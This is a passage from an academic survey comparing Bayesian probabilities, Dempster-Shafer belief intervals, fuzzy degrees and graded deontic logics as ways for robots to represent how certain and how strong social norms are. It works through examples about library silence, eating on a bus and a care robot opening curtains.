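Defenders of the probabilistic view can reply that the mistake is in the list of hypotheses, not in the use of probabilities. Bayes' rule does not limit a robot to "strict norm" and "no norm", so a designer could add a weak norm, as in the example, or ten grades of strength. Cranefield's newcomer could calculate the odds of each candidate norm at several rates of compliance and punishment, and Oldenburg and Tan's formula already has a separate cost term for each norm.

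In psychology, *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) similarly extends Bayesian models to what observers conclude when they see an authority punish someone. Some observers can learn a norm from the punishment while others come to see the authority as less legitimate, and the model explains how both reactions can be rational.

The reply is correct, but it changes what the robot stores. The robot now has probabilities of 0.03 for a strict norm, 0.68 for a weak one and 0.30 for none, instead of one probability for the norm of silence, and it needs a separate penalty for each hypothesis. With the earlier penalties of 10 and 4 units, the expected penalty for speaking is 0.03 × 10 + 0.68 × 4, or about 3 units. The robot with two hypotheses would have calculated 0.8. The new scheme can also represent Case B, by assigning a probability of 1 to the weak norm.

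Three grades of strength would turn Oldenburg and Tan's 68 candidates into 204, and the designer would also have to assume how people behave under each grade. In the library example, the weak norm differs from the strict one only in how many visitors comply. That difference in prevalence indicates strength only if people follow weaker norms less often, and other explanations may fit seven silent visitors equally well.

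Enforcement is another possible guide to a norm's strength. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a language model enters a group with a hidden conversational norm and records its best guess at the norm and where it is uncertain. It separately rates each member's enforcement of the norm as "none", "weak" or "strong", based on corrections, disapproval and refusals to engage. Members who object to every violation could still be rated "strong" even if many others break the norm.

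## Dempster-Shafer intervals on yes-or-no norms

A single probability cannot show whether a robot lacks evidence about a norm or has plenty of conflicting evidence. Dempster-Shafer belief intervals can, as in the two-coin example, so several research groups have used them to store norms. In these systems, a norm still either holds or does not, and the interval describes the evidence for it.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

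Dempster-Shafer theory starts with a frame of discernment, which is a list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. For the question of whether a library bans talking, the frame contains "ban" and "no ban". The theory distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of answers, based on the evidence. Mass on a single answer supports that answer. Mass on the whole frame represents ignorance, because it supports neither answer over the other.

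Belief in a claim is the total mass that supports it, and plausibility is the total mass that does not contradict it:

belief(A) = sum of the masses of all sets that lie inside A

plausibility(A) = sum of the masses of all sets that overlap with A = 1 − belief(not A).

Suppose a librarian tells the robot there is a ban, and the robot considers the librarian 80% reliable. The robot puts a mass of 0.8 on "ban" and 0.2 on the whole frame. None of the mass goes to "no ban", because doubts about the librarian are not evidence that the library allows talking. The belief interval for a ban is therefore 0.8 to 1. Then a visitor whom the robot considers 50% reliable says there is no ban. For this testimony, the robot puts 0.5 on "no ban" and 0.5 on the whole frame.

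Dempster's rule of combination multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the answers that the two masses' sets have in common.

| | Visitor: "no ban" (0.5) | Visitor: either answer (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian: "ban" (0.8) | nothing in common, 0.4 | "ban", 0.4 |
| Librarian: either answer (0.2) | "no ban", 0.1 | either answer, 0.1 |

The mass of 0.4 in the first cell is the conflict between the two sources, usually written K. The rule drops it and divides the other masses by 1 − K, here 0.6, so that they add up to 1 again. The resulting masses are 0.67 for a ban, 0.17 for no ban and 0.17 for the whole frame, so the interval for a ban is 0.67 to 0.83.

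In case A, the robot divides all its confidence between a strict ban and no norm, so its interval is 0.4 to 0.4. In case B, the interval is 1 to 1, as it would be for a strict norm that the robot was equally sure of.

### The case for intervals

In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus give two main reasons for using Dempster-Shafer theory. A robot needs no starting probabilities, which would be hard to obtain for norms, and it can represent ignorance explicitly, which many systems can't do. In the NormGym benchmark of Li and colleagues, for example, a language model's low confidence score could mean either that the model has little evidence or that its evidence conflicts.

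Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, develops the argument further with a frame of three answers: an action is obligatory, optional or impermissible. With no better information, a Bayesian learner would often start by giving each answer a probability of 1/3. It would then assign a probability of 2/3 to the action not being obligatory, without any evidence for this. A learner that uses masses can instead assign all its mass to the whole frame, which favors none of the three answers.

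Olson also objects to counting what people say, because they don't always say what they think. For example, a visitor to an island wants to know whether its people consider shoes obligatory in public. In the library, a resident whispers that one doesn't have to wear them. Later a barista, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on shoes. The visitor gives the resident a reliability of 0.9 and the barista 0.3. The resident's remark leaves open whether shoes are optional or forbidden, so its mass of 0.9 goes to the set of these two answers. Dempster's rule then gives an interval of 0.86 to 0.96 for the claim that the islanders don't consider shoes obligatory.

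A single observation can be ambiguous. Olson and Forbus describe a child in a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody objects, so the custom may be obligatory or optional. A learner can assign mass to the two possibilities together without dividing it between them.

Sarathy and colleagues add that intervals keep norms separate from the evidence for them. Observed behavior, a sign on the wall and a spoken instruction can all change the interval on a norm without changing the norm itself.

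A robot could also use probabilities. *Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) presents the language of belief functions as a generalization of the Bayesian one, but says that the Bayesian language can model evidence too. A Bayesian robot could keep a probability distribution over the endorsement rate and narrow it as more people answered. A robot that uses intervals needs no starting probabilities, but it does need to know how reliable its sources are. Olson and Forbus set this reliability to 0.9 for every sentence. Olson later suggests that a listener estimate how often it would speak honestly in the speaker's position, but concedes that a machine has no such experience to start from.

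### Learning intervals from a survey

Sarathy and colleagues attach the interval to the deontic category. They write a norm as

D_C^[α, β] A,

where D is "obligatory", "forbidden" or "permitted", C is the context and A is the action. The lower number α is the belief that the norm holds, and β is its plausibility. With an interval of 1 to 1, the formula becomes an ordinary norm without uncertainty. In their handwritten examples for a library, the ban on yelling has an interval of 0.9 to 1, the ban on talking has 0.3 to 0.6, and an obligation to talk has 0 to 0.3.

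A learner computes the intervals from evidence from sources such as visitors, librarians and signs. Each source endorses a norm, rejects it or leaves it unknown, and the learner can give more weight to reliable sources. Behavior counts as endorsement, so somebody who sits quietly in the library endorses the obligation to be quiet. The learner therefore uses the prevalence of a behavior as a proxy for endorsement of the norm.

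The data came from two surveys. The list of actions came from 100 people who typed in norms for pictures of everyday scenes. Another 360 people then judged 14 actions for each picture they saw. Seven were those the first group had named most often for that scene, and seven came from other scenes. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the same surveys and reports that, for the library scene, people accepted the seven library actions as permitted 99% of the time and the seven from other scenes 43% of the time.

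An endorsement rate also depends on how the question is asked. Only 32% of people in the first survey thought to mention that one may use computers in a library, but 95% of people in the second survey said yes when asked about it directly.

The learning algorithm starts from complete ignorance, an interval of 0 to 1, and goes through the participants one at a time:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the new answers

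new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility given the new answers.

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, so the update is a running average and behaves quite differently from Dempster's rule. A yes pulls both ends of the interval toward 1, and a no pulls them toward 0. If p₂ is 0.1, a first answer of yes changes the interval from 0–1 to 0.1–1, and a no after that changes it to 0.09–0.9. Each answer shrinks the interval by a tenth of its width, whether or not it agrees with earlier answers.

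### A narrower interval that is wrong

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated agents that walk through a library into a boardroom. One agent always knows which room it is in. The other is unsure near the doorway, so it counts what it observes there partly toward the library's norms and partly toward the boardroom's. The table shows some of the permissions the agents learned.

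| Permission | Share of people who said yes | Agent sure of its context | Agent unsure of its context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 1.00 | 0.63 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Drinking in the library | no data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

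The agent that had information about its context did well. All ten intervals it learned from data contain the share of people who said yes. For drinking in the library, where it had no data, its interval stayed at 0 to 1.

All ten intervals are between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, so the interval for talking, on which people were split, is as wide as the one for reading, which everyone permitted. The lower end is always about 0.63 times the share of people who said yes, and the upper end is about 0.37 higher. The interval therefore depends on the endorsement rate and how much data the agent has processed. Disagreement shifts it up or down but does not widen it. This suggests that the uncertainty left in the intervals does not reflect the imperfect agreement among the participants, although Sarathy and colleagues write that it does.

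The agent that was unsure of its context learned an interval of 0.57 to 0.78 for talking in the library. This is narrower than the interval learned by the agent that knew where it was, and it excludes the true rate of 0.42. Six of the unsure agent's ten intervals exclude the true rate, some only slightly. Its intervals are narrower than the other agent's for all four actions that it could observe in both rooms.

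Sarathy and colleagues expected an agent that doubts its context to be less certain whether a norm applies, but also to have narrower intervals because it collects observations for both rooms at the doorway. In the simulation, the extra observations had the larger effect. The agent's doubt about whether the norm applied distorted its data, but the interval does not reflect that doubt and looks like good evidence that most people allow talking in the library.

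### What the center of the interval measures

Sarathy and colleagues call the center of the interval both a certainty and an endorsement rate. In their companion paper on mental representations, they also describe it first as the degree to which it is true that the norm applies, and later as the level of agreement among the people asked.

The algorithm estimates the endorsement rate, because a running average of yes and no answers approaches the share of people who say yes. If the center of the interval were instead a degree of truth, as in fuzzy logic, the robot could be certain that talking in the library is permitted to some extent. While data are scarce, the center is a biased estimate of the endorsement rate. For reading, it is about 0.82 even though everyone said yes, because the initial ignorance still affects it.

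None of the four descriptions mentions strength, and the formula has no term for it. The surveys couldn't have measured it either, since they asked questions such as "Are you allowed to do this here?" and accepted only a yes or a no. Sarathy and colleagues say that norms may apply more strongly in some parts of a library than in others. They also list frowns among the things a newcomer can learn from, but the data can record a frown only as a source's yes or no.

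The intervals in the handwritten examples could be mistaken for strengths, because the ban on yelling has a higher interval than the ban on talking and yelling is also the worse offense. But the intervals would be the same if the library's users found yelling only a little annoying, as long as they still agreed on forbidding it. A designer could put an interval around a strength value instead, but the robot would then need a scale of strength in addition to its yes-or-no norms.

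### Intervals on a real robot

Ali Ayub and Alan Wagner put this representation on the humanoid robot Pepper in *What am I allowed to do here?* An experimenter drove Pepper to ten places on a university campus: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. At each place, Pepper asked up to three randomly chosen questions about which of its six actions were permitted. The experimenter typed in answers based on the earlier survey results.

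Pepper learned the same interval, 0 to 0, for "watch" in a bathroom and "talk loudly" in an office. In Pepper's list of actions, "watch" means to record images with its camera. Filming people in a bathroom seriously violates their privacy, while talking loudly in an office is a nuisance, but Pepper's memory does not record that the first is worse.

Mixed answers produced wider intervals. The experimenter said that Pepper could not talk quietly in the first library but could in the second, and the interval changed from 0–0 to 0–0.5. Other norms ended up with 0.5–1. Since Pepper saw only two places of each kind, these intervals must also have come from one yes and one no, and the order of the answers probably explains the difference. Pepper combined the two answers about talking quietly into one uncertain norm about libraries in general. It should have kept two definite norms, one for each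 library, because both answers could be correct if one library is stricter than the other.

Becoming certain after a single answer also conflicts with the purpose of the theory. If Pepper had put 0.9 on the answer and 0.1 on the whole frame, its interval after one yes would have been 0.9 to 1, and it could still have learned from the next person. Ayub and Wagner assume that the human partner always answers correctly. They leave using these norms to choose the robot's actions for future work.

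### Intervals for polite requests

The same algorithm can learn conventions of polite speech. A customer who says "I could use some water" to a waiter usually wants the waiter to bring some, but someone who says it at a gym may just mean they are thirsty. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, asked 163 people what the speakers of such sentences might mean. Another 37 people then chose among the suggested meanings while imagining themselves in a restaurant or at a friend's house, as a waiter or not.

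When the listener was a waiter, 84% of the answers took "Can you get some noodles?" as a request to fetch noodles, and the algorithm learned an interval of 0.57 to 0.84 for this meaning. 27% of the answers took it as a question about permission to have noodles, for which the algorithm learned an interval of 0.19 to 0.46. The shares add up to more than 100% because participants could choose several meanings. As in the library simulation, the width of the intervals depended on the amount of data. The selected norms that covered every setting were based on 74 sets of answers and had intervals about 0.08 wide. Those for a single setting or role were based on about half as many and had intervals 0.24 to 0.29 wide.

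Wen and colleagues choose norms for a robot by keeping those whose interval is centered above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 left 115 norms, and one of 0.81 left six. Using the center brings back the problem that intervals were meant to solve, since the intervals 0.5 to 0.5 and 0 to 1 have the same center. They mention that a designer could instead apply the threshold to the lower end, which would favor norms with a lot of evidence.

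An endorsement rate is a more reasonable measure of confidence here than in the library. The robot has to guess what one speaker means, and if most people would use the sentence to make a request, this speaker probably is too. Whether the community has a single rule matters less, and a robot that is unsure can ask the speaker.

### Five opinions about eating on a bus

Olson and Forbus's system, which learns norms from English sentences, stores a norm's deontic category and its prevalence in separate slots. It can therefore learn both that stealing is impermissible and that people sometimes steal.

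The system sorts the wording of an instruction into three categories. "Should", "must", "ought to" and plain commands mean that an action is obligatory. "Can" and "may" mean that it is optional, and "should not", "must not", "cannot" and "do not" mean that it is impermissible. The choice between words like "should" and "must" is among the clearest signs of a norm's strength that a listener gets, but the system discards this difference before it calculates any interval.

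The system assigns a mass of 0.9 to each sentence's category and 0.1 to the whole frame, because trust in a speaker is never complete. It combines these masses with Dempster's rule and accepts a norm if the midpoint of the resulting interval is at least 0.9. One sentence is enough, because it gives an interval of 0.9 to 1, whose midpoint is 0.95.

In a test with 100 sentences about norms and 135 others, the system correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The test included no outright contradictions about how to evaluate an action. When sentences conflicted, as with "You can eat in the kitchen" and "You should eat in the kitchen", Olson and Forbus asked only whether the action was permissible, and both sentences implied that it was.

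One worked example contains contradictory statements. A bus driver says one may eat on the bus, two friends say one shouldn't, a stranger says one should, and a sign says one can. The following table shows the masses recalculated after each statement.

| Latest statement | Optional | Impermissible | Obligatory | Whole frame | What the system believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: "may" | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | Optional |
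| First friend: "should not" | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.053 | None of the three |
| Second friend: "do not" | 0.083 | 0.908 | 0 | 0.009 | Impermissible |
| Stranger: "should" | 0.076 | 0.839 | 0.076 | 0.008 | None of the three |
| Sign: "can" | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.043 | 0.005 | None of the three |

After the robot has heard five people who contradict one another, its interval for "impermissible" is 0.476 to 0.481. The width of the interval, which represents the robot's ignorance, is 0.005, a twentieth of the 0.1 it was after the driver's clear statement alone.

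The last step of Dempster's rule produces this result. Before that step, "optional" and "impermissible" have masses of 0.00099 each, "obligatory" has 0.00009 and the whole frame has 0.00001. These add up to 0.00208, and the other 0.998 is conflict. The last step removes the conflict and multiplies the remaining masses by about 480 so that they add up to 1. A robot with plenty of balanced evidence and no conflict would have the same final numbers.

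The narrow interval also makes the robot's unstable view look stable. If two more passengers said that eating was forbidden, the mass on "impermissible" would jump from 0.476 to about 0.99.

Dempster's rule removes conflict because it assumes that all the sources are reporting on a single fact. If eating on the bus is either optional or impermissible, the driver and the friends can't all be right, so the rule excludes that possibility. Olson likewise explains the conflict between the resident and the barista by saying that if they disagree, they can't both be reliable members of the same population. But people who disagree about a norm may all be reporting their own views reliably, and the rule can't represent a community divided in this way.

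When every answer has a mass of 0.9, Dempster's rule multiplies the odds in the majority's favor by 10 for each person in its lead. Suppose a robot asks 100 people whether talking is permitted in a library, and 42 say yes and 58 say no. The majority leads by 16, so the rule puts the odds against permission at about 10¹⁶ to 1. The running average used by Sarathy and colleagues would end up near 0.42. Both systems store belief intervals on norms, but the interval from Dempster's rule measures doubt about whether the norm exists, while the interval from the running average measures the share of people who endorse it.

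The odds of 10¹⁶ to 1 would be correct if there were one rule and each person independently had a 90% chance of knowing it and otherwise gave an unrelated answer. A split of 42 to 58 would then almost never occur, so the enormous conflict is evidence that these assumptions are wrong, and Dempster's rule discards that evidence. Independence is doubtful too, since the two friends on the bus may have learned the rule from each other. *Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence* combines a man's testimony with a thermometer reading, first treating them as independent and then as dependent, and gets different results. The paper stresses that Dempster's rule applies only to the independent case, though one can also derive belief functions for the dependent case.

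### Other ways to handle disagreement

Defenders of intervals can reply that these problems come from Dempster's rule and that the theory allows other rules. Olson's 2025 dissertation, the most developed successor to these systems, modifies Dempster's rule in two ways. First, a listener must always leave some mass on the whole frame, which prevents some strange results in which a fully trusted speaker overrides all the others. This makes no difference in the bus example, where every statement already leaves 0.1 on the whole frame. Second, combining a statement with itself changes nothing. A person could still flood the evidence with new statements of the same opinion, so Olson suggests counting only the latest statement from each speaker.

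Olson also adds moral axioms, such as a prohibition on harming anyone, which override whatever the system learns from people. This creates two grades of norm, but the designer chooses which norms belong in the higher grade, and the system can't learn from testimony that one custom matters more than another.

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) presents SocialBot, a program that treats conflicting statements as rules with exceptions instead of using intervals. If a user forbids it to share their preferences and later allows it to share the ones about juice, the later statement creates an exception. SocialBot gave the correct response in all 1,536 test dialogues. This approach suits a norm that belongs to one person and can be changed at will, but on the bus it would let the most recent speaker override everyone who spoke earlier.

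A robot could also keep the conflict. *Belief Functions and Default Reasoning* (2013) notes that in the transferable belief model, a version of the theory by Philippe Smets and Robert Kennes, mass may remain on the empty set, which contains no answers. After the five statements about the bus, this version would leave 0.998 on the empty set. The robot could then detect that its sources contradict each other and look for the reason, such as a rule that differs between bus lines. If it moved the conflict to the whole frame instead, it could not distinguish five contradictory statements from almost no evidence.

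*A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* (2023) combines Dempster-Shafer theory with a topological account of evidence. In that account, an agent with contradictory evidence can still form consistent beliefs, because it distinguishes the arguments its evidence allows from those it accepts as justification.

Averaging may be the simplest way to handle a divided community. In *Towards a computational model of social norms*, Bölöni, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) use Dempster's rule to update one observer's beliefs. For a crowd, they add up fractional masses instead, so each of 100 people contributes a hundredth of the total.

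| Method | Optional | Impermissible | Obligatory | Whole frame | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.043 | 0.005 | removed |
| Conflict kept on the empty set | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.998 |
| Conflict moved to the whole frame | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.998 | none |
| Average of the five statements | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.10 | none |

The average preserves the split of two, two and one among the speakers, along with the 10% doubt about each of them, but agreement never makes the robot more certain. If all five had said that eating was optional, the interval would be 0.9 to 1, the same as after the driver's statement alone, whereas Dempster's rule would give 0.99999 to 1. Averaging is therefore better suited to estimating how many people endorse a norm than to finding out whether a posted rule exists, which it does poorly.

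Bölöni and colleagues also restrict the intervals to factual questions. They model a scam on the Spanish Steps in Rome, in which a seller hands a tourist a flower as if it were a gift and then demands money. One factual question is whether the two are engaged in a commercial transaction. With masses of 0.4 for yes, 0.1 for no and 0.5 for the whole frame, the interval for yes is 0.4 to 0.9. The model uses separate, graded scores for politeness and dignity to measure how much an action offends against the culture's values. For example, how offensively the tourist tries to return the flower affects the tourist's politeness score and the seller's dignity score.

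## Fuzzy degrees and what they measure

Fuzzy degrees measure how true a vague statement is. They seem to suit norms, since many norms contain vague words such as "close" or "loud". Designers and logicians have used them on norms to measure how well a vague condition fits, how strong an obligation is and, mistakenly, how sure the robot is.

### Membership functions and connectives

In ordinary set theory, an object either belongs to a set or doesn't. A fuzzy set has a membership function, which assigns each object a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For people queuing at a cash machine, a designer might decide that any distance up to 0.6 meters is fully "too close" and any distance from 1.2 meters is not too close at all. Between these points, the degree could fall in a straight line:

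degree of "too close" at d meters = (1.2 − d) / (1.2 − 0.6).

At 90 centimeters the degree is 0.5, so if the norm forbids standing too close, the statement "standing here is forbidden" is true to degree 0.5.

Fuzzy logic also needs rules for combining degrees. In the original version, "A and B" gets the smaller of the two degrees, "A or B" gets the larger, and "not A" gets 1 minus the degree of A. At 90 centimeters, "forbidden and not forbidden" therefore gets min(0.5, 1 − 0.5) = 0.5. This makes some sense for a borderline case, since a person at that distance both is and isn't too close. But the probability that something is both forbidden and not forbidden is always 0. A robot that is unsure whether a library bans talking should therefore assign probability 0, not 0.5, to the ban both existing and not existing.

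Changing the rule for "and" does not remove the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two common alternatives, multiplying the degrees and using the Łukasiewicz rule, max(x + y − 1, 0). The table shows the result of each rule when A has the value 0.5.

| Rule | "A and not A" | "A and A" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |
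| Probability | 0 | 0.5 |

The Łukasiewicz rule matches probability for "A and not A" but gives the wrong value for "A and A". No fuzzy rule can match both, because fuzzy logic is truth-functional, meaning that the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. Both columns combine 0.5 with 0.5, so a fuzzy rule must give the same result in each. The probability of a compound statement also depends on how its parts are related.

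Dubois and Prade (1996), in *New Trends and Open Problems in Fuzzy Logic and Approximate Reasoning*, distinguish three meanings of a fuzzy set: similarity, preference and uncertainty. For a norm, similarity corresponds to how well a situation fits a vague condition, and preference comes close to the norm's strength. Fuzzy sets can also represent uncertainty, but this requires possibility theory, whose rules are not fully truth-functional. So it is a mistake to use the fuzzy connectives to combine the robot's confidence in different claims.

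### Fuzzy rules on a Nao robot

In SONAR, a control architecture for social robots (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024), fuzzy degrees mainly describe how well vague conditions fit. One set of rules interprets the situation. A distance of two meters might count as "low" to degree 0.8 and "medium" to degree 0.2, and a low distance suggests that a conversation is personal. Another set adjusts how the robot acts. The robot should speak quietly if the situation is personal, at medium volume if it is social, and loudly if it is public. The robot then converts the resulting fuzzy degrees into a single volume setting, a step called defuzzification.

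Obligations and prohibitions have a separate format without degrees. Each consists of a condition, a label ("obligation" or "prohibition") and the action or goal it concerns. For example, the robot must greet a person at a social distance if it hasn't greeted them yet, and it must not bring up a topic before the greeting.

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested the architecture on Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each of 25 adults talked to the robot twice, once when it used SONAR's social rules and once when it ran as a plain chatbot without them. With the rules, the robot greeted 96% of the participants correctly and responded suitably to 72% when they were supposed to tell it a secret. It recognized their interest in an object in only 52% of cases. Across the five tasks, its average success rate was 77%. Its accuracy, which also accounts for responses at the wrong moment, was 63%. Participants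 rated the robot's behavior as more appropriate with the social rules, but their trust in the two versions did not differ significantly.

The study provides little evidence about the fuzzy part of the system. The chatbot version also lacked the rules that made the other robot start conversations and look where people looked, so any of these differences could explain the ratings. The robot was supposed to recognize a secret partly by the person moving closer, but no participant moved noticeably closer, so it had to rely on phrases such as "don't tell anyone".

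One of the robot's mistakes came from ignoring doubt about whether a norm applied. The robot was supposed to behave like a subordinate when a participant put on a captain's hat. It did so every time, but in 11 cases it also did so at the wrong moment, because it took any visible hat as proof that it was talking to a captain, even one still on the table.

### Learning what "medium distance" means

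SONAR can also adjust its membership functions to a new society, although Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad switched this off for the Nao study because it needs more data than one session provides. The functions are trapezoids. Each has a core where the degree is 1 and slopes on both sides where it falls to 0. Once the robot has collected enough observations of, say, social situations, it takes a rule such as "in social situations, keep a medium distance" and changes "medium" in three steps:

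1. It stretches the range of the functions to cover all the distances it observed.
2. It moves the core of "medium" toward the average observed distance.
3. It widens or narrows the core to bring its width closer to the standard deviation of those distances.

The test used two simulated societies, one where people kept an average "medium" distance of 0.92 meters and one where they kept 1 meter. The robot knew the rules for eight kinds of situation but had to learn what "low", "medium" and "high" meant for distance, volume and movement. When it needed ten observations per situation, it made its first adjustment after 73 interactions. On a measure that pools the three variables, the error in the centers of the cores averaged between 6 and 15 over all 1,000 interactions but only 0.30 to 0.36 over the last 200. Telling the robot the wrong kind of situation 20% of the time barely changed the error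 over the last 200. The error in the widths stayed higher, at about 0.6 to 2.2.

In these simulations, the robot learned the meanings of words in norms it already had. It could not doubt that people keep a medium distance in social situations, because the designer had supplied that rule. It also could not learn how much people care about the rule. If people in one society stood at widely varying distances, the robot would give "medium" a wider core. But the variation could mean that the word covers a wide range, that groups within the society have different customs, or that the norm is weak and people often ignore it. The membership function would be the same in all three cases.

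The architecture has no number for a norm's strength. The closest equivalent in the Nao experiments is the fixed order in which the robot considers its plans, with greetings first, but this order does not measure how bad a violation is. It is less clear whether the architecture represents doubt. Under one interpretation rule, a situation is "very likely" to be personal if the distance is low. A result of 0.8 for "personal" could therefore mean that the conversation is fairly personal or that it is probably personal. This ambiguity may be harmless when the robot is choosing how loudly to speak, since a moderately low voice is a reasonable compromise either way. It matters more for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to tell someone else what the person said.

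### Is the user dressed?

Newer work on fuzzy norms in robots has a similar design. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, consider a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should open them if the user is dressed. If the user is undressed, it should keep them closed unless the user is highly distressed.

To decide whether someone is dressed, the robot adds up degrees for the different kinds of clothing they are wearing and compares the sum with a threshold, here 0.8. A dress gets 1, so it is enough by itself. A top (0.4) and trousers (0.5) are enough together, but a sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) are not. A second sock adds nothing to the sum.

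For distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Fuzzy rules link combinations of these to low, medium or high distress, which have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each rule fits only as well as its worst-fitting condition, and the robot takes a weighted average:

distress = Σ (value of the rule's result × how well the rule fits) / Σ (how well the rule fits).

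Suppose a rule for medium distress outputs 0.5 and fits to degree 0.55, while a rule for high distress outputs 0.8 and fits to degree 0.45. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi's example has the same result, and since their threshold is 0.6, the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. The conditions hold by degree, but the robot either opens the curtains or keeps them closed, so a result of 0.59 would have kept them closed.

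Assadi and Inverardi argue that degrees suit ethical rules better than probabilities do. In winter, a person is more likely to wear socks than a sundress, but only the sundress makes them dressed, so the probability of wearing a garment is a poor measure of how dressed someone is. The robot may still need probabilities to represent its uncertainty about what the person is wearing. Suppose a chair blocks the camera's view of a user, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the user wearing a dress and wearing nothing. The user is dressed to degree 1 or 0, so treating them as half dressed would be wrong in both cases.

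They also describe their numbers sometimes as the possibility that a rule applies and sometimes as its strength or applicability. These meanings can mix in the clothing degrees, which come from how comfortable the user is with each kind of clothing. A low number for a T-shirt may mean that the user strongly objects to being seen in only a T-shirt, rather than that "dressed" fits badly.

Vague conditions are a familiar problem in law, where scholars call this vagueness "open texture". In *Combining Fuzzy Logic and Formal Argumentation*, da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues use graded categories to model arguments about how to interpret vague legal terms.

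### Obligations that hold to a degree

Some logicians attach the degree to the obligation itself. Gustafsson, de Lima and Peterson (2009), in *Deontic logic for obligations that vary in degrees*, start with an example of two sinking cruise ships. Rescuing the passengers of the first is easy and safe, while rescuing those of the second is difficult and dangerous. They say one ought to rescue both groups, but the second obligation holds to a lower degree. Nothing in the example is vague, and it shows that their degrees can reflect the burden on the person who has to comply as well as how much others demand.

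In their logic, every possible world has a value, which they rescale so that the worst available world gets 0 and the best gets 1. The degree of an obligation then depends on how good a world can be in which someone violates it:

degree to which p is obligatory = 1 − (rescaled value of the best world in which p is false).

Suppose the delivery robot can stay silent, announce itself or shout, and these worlds have values of 10, 6 and 0, which rescale to 1, 0.6 and 0. The best world without silence is the one with the announcement, so silence is obligatory to degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The best world with shouting has a value of 0, so not shouting is obligatory to degree 1. The logic thus represents a mild norm and a strict one without doubt or vagueness.

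But the degrees also depend on what else the robot could do. If it could smash a window, with a value of −10, the rescaled value of an announcement would rise to 16/20 = 0.8 and the degree of the obligation to be silent would fall to 0.2, even though the library's users would mind the announcement just as much as before. If the robot could only stay silent or announce itself, silence would be obligatory to degree 1 whether the penalty for speaking was 4 or 10. Variance voting has a similar problem because it removes differences in strength by rescaling. A robot that needs to compare norms across situations would have to keep the original values.

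Gustafsson and colleagues deny that these degrees are probabilities. If they were, the degrees for silence and for making noise would add up to 1, so making noise would be fully obligatory wherever silence was not obligatory at all. In their logic, both degrees can be 0, in which case the robot may make noise or stay silent. The objection does not apply to de Wit and colleagues, who use the probability that silence is obligatory. That probability and the probability that making noise is obligatory can both be 0.

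They reject fuzzy logic too, and their degrees do not follow its rules. In the example with three worlds, silence is obligatory to degree 0.4 and making noise to degree 0, so fuzzy logic's maximum rule would give 0.4 to an obligation to be either silent or noisy. Their formula gives it 1, because the robot is always one or the other. A statement such as "silence is obligatory to a degree above 0.3" is either true or false in their logic, so obligations can have degrees even if truth does not.

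An extension of the logic ranks the worlds separately for each relevant value. Opening the curtains might be best for a distressed user's health and worst for their privacy. The robot would then have one obligation to open them and another to keep them closed, but no obligation to do both, which is impossible. The care robot's threshold resolves the same conflict without recording that one obligation was overridden.

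### The case for degrees of truth

Fermüller (2025), in *A Logical Framework for Graded Deontic Reasoning*, makes the best case for treating statements about obligations as true to different degrees. "You should not kill innocent children", "You should not lie" and "You should be polite" don't seem equally true. People also say things like "The richer one is, the more one should donate to charity", which compare degrees directly. A logic with only two truth values can't express these comparisons. A graded logic can equate the degree of truth of "p should be the case" with how good p is, so that the existing mathematics of fuzzy logic applies.

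Fermüller points out that speakers modify statements about obligations with words such as "very much", "barely" and "probably". This evidence is ambiguous because the words can express different things. Someone who says "You should probably take off your shoes" may be unsure whether the household has a strict rule, while someone who says "You should barely bother" is talking about how little it matters. Fermüller does separate the two in theory, holding that values for goodness are distinct from values for uncertainty. The project is also open to another option, common in linguistics, on which "should" is plainly true once the degree of goodness passes a threshold that depends on the context.

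Degrees may also help when a group has to agree on norms. Suppose three librarians judge whether robots should be quiet, fast, or both. The first says yes to all three, the second says yes only to quiet, and the third says yes only to fast. A majority then says robots should be quiet and a majority says they should be fast, but a majority also denies that they should be both. Letting people agree by degrees does not solve such problems in general, but Fermüller shows in *Judgment Aggregation with Fuzzy Deontic Logics* (2024) that there are more ways to reach a consistent collective judgment if the graded statements are about what should be the case. Fermüller adapts a logic by Dellunde and Godo, which grades statements about norms but leaves the norms themselves yes-or-no.

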